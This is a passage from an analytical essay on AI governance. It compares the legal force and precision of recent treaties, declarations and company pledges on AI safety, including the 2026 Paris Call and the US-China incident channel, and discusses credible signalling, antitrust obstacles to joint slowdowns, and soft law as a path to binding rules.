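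A spoken promise can have legal force. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a remark its foreign minister made in 1919 about Danish claims to Greenland. But the minister had recorded his words, and both governments knew what he had said. Although the Lima pledge on human control covered only nuclear weapons, its wording was at least public and fixed.

These arrangements could still be useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

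### Europe, Paris and the United Nations

One AI agreement, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, was written as a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. The treaty needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, to take effect, and a year later it still had too few.

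Parties to the convention must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. They may apply its obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies' use of AI in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. The treaty with the most legal force therefore does almost nothing about military uses and frontier research, which this debate mostly concerns.

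The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is closer to that subject but has no legal force. According to the text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. That commitment is fairly clear, but the promise to support outside evaluation is looser because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

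Even the text and signatories of the 2026 Paris call on AI safety and security vary between official versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch page, published a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Treaty negotiators normally settle on one authentic text before anyone signs.

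The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration is too weak. The complaint is fair, though a declaration with shared risk limits might have attracted fewer companies.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that countries start with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

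The next day he told the Security Council that states should urgently negotiate a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For advanced AI in general he again asked only for a "framework", which could be a treaty or a declaration. Asking for a framework is probably realistic given the one-year deadline. His call is a proposal and commits nobody.

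| Commitment or proposal | Legal force | Precision | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states bound by it | Low, with broad exemptions | Weak: a conference of the parties and national overseers |
| US-China incident channel | None apparent | Low, since "incident" has no public definition | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | None apparent | Low, with two spoken versions | None |
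| Paris Call | None | Mixed | No new body |
| Guterres's framework | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, if states accept his proposal |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | None | Could be high, if companies agree on numbers | None yet |

### Company pledges

Companies cannot make treaties, so they usually make commitments through public statements. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The same month, Trump gathered executives to sign an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly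 self-regulation.

The September slowdowns resemble the withdrawals of 1991 because each company acted on its own and could hope that others would follow. Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal of 30 November goes further by asking rivals to accept common limits, perhaps measured by perplexity. A company that stops at a shared limit needs some assurance that its rivals will stop there too. According to The Brussels Times, the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

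Companies can also rewrite their own pledges. In 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025 without needing outside approval, citing global competition for leadership in AI among other reasons.

National law can give a company's promise some force. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke public privacy promises, on the ground that they had deceived consumers. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. A company that makes a specific safety claim may face similar action. But vague pledges are hard to enforce this way, so lawyers have a reason to avoid specific commitments.

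### When to believe a rival

A pledge is evidence of a rival's sincerity only if rivals that intend to keep it are more likely to make it than those that don't. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is sincere. If 90 percent of sincere rivals and 80 percent of insincere ones would sign a declaration, the rival's signature raises that estimate only to 53 percent (0.45 divided by 0.85).

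Now suppose the rival takes a step that would hurt it if it planned to race, such as letting outside auditors monitor its largest cluster. If 80 percent of sincere rivals and 20 percent of insincere ones would do this, the estimated chance that the rival is sincere rises to 80 percent. A second, independent step of the same kind raises it to 94 percent. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that greatly feared being left behind needed to be about 83 percent confident before it would hold back. Two such steps would give it enough confidence, while a declaration would hardly help.

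The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar method for the superpowers in 1962. One side announces a limited concession, carries it out whatever the other side does, invites a response, and makes further concessions if the other side reciprocates. Each concession has to be small enough that the side making it stays safe if the other doesn't reciprocate, but large enough to be noticed. An AI company could delay one training run on these terms, but it could not safely give up its lead all at once.

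A company that publicly slows its development work may lose customers and staff to one that has not signed a pledge. Pledges could be written to take effect only when every leading developer had joined, but then a single company could block them by refusing to join.

### Whether competition law forbids a joint slowdown

A company is free to slow down on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to do so might be illegal. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was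 harmful.

European law is more permissive, because it allows some agreements that restrict competition but bring wider benefits. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, since buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on exhaust-cleaning technology beyond what the law required. Agreements to limit AI would be meant to protect the public, like the washing machine agreement, but they would also hold back technical progress, like the carmakers' cartel.

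The legal risk is lower for other kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share information about security flaws, develop common tests and lobby together for regulation. Agreeing to limit capability, or exchanging plans for training and release, would be much riskier.

A supportive government could remove most of the antitrust obstacle. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement the government has approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used that power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A hostile government could leave companies exposed to antitrust claims. Trump wrote before the September summit, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", and the Department of Justice also enforces American competition law. Companies that want common limits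 should therefore seek official approval before they agree on any numbers.

### Stepping stone or substitute

Supporters of soft law argue that it helps governments reach treaties later, because officials get used to working together, experts settle on definitions, and governments learn what a commitment requires before they make it binding. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed a gradual approach of this kind, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify commitments, and then a global alert system.

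Nuclear accidents provide the most relevant precedent. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that might cross borders. The Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. Five months after the accident, governments turned the guidelines into a binding convention, which took effect a month later. Voluntary rules from the 1980s that asked exporters of hazardous chemicals to get an importing country's consent took longer to become binding, with a treaty adopted in 1998.

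Critics reply that a declaration can relieve the pressure for anything stronger. At the 1992 Rio summit, governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests and adopted a non-binding statement of principles instead. They have since added other non-binding agreements, but there is still no global forest treaty.

Company pledges can also delay binding rules. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Union held off on legislation. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, and binding limits followed in 2009. The delay lasted a decade, but the pledge gave regulators an agreed measure and clear proof that promises were not enough.

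These cases don't show what would have happened without the soft commitment. States often choose declarations because they do not want a treaty, so the lack of a forest treaty may be due more to opposition from countries that sold timber and cleared land than to any effect of the principles. People are also more likely to remember the guidelines that became conventions than the many that did not.

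Still, the successful cases (the nuclear guidelines, the chemical rules and the carmakers' target) were all precise enough for others to use as the basis of a law. Among the recent AI commitments, the Paris promise on shutdown comes closest. The US-China incident channel would be far more useful in a crisis if the two governments had already agreed what to report, how soon and to whom. They could do that in the dialogue they have set up, without the global governance that Kratsios rejects. But preparing a text and waiting until an accident to make it binding works only if the first serious accident leaves time to negotiate.
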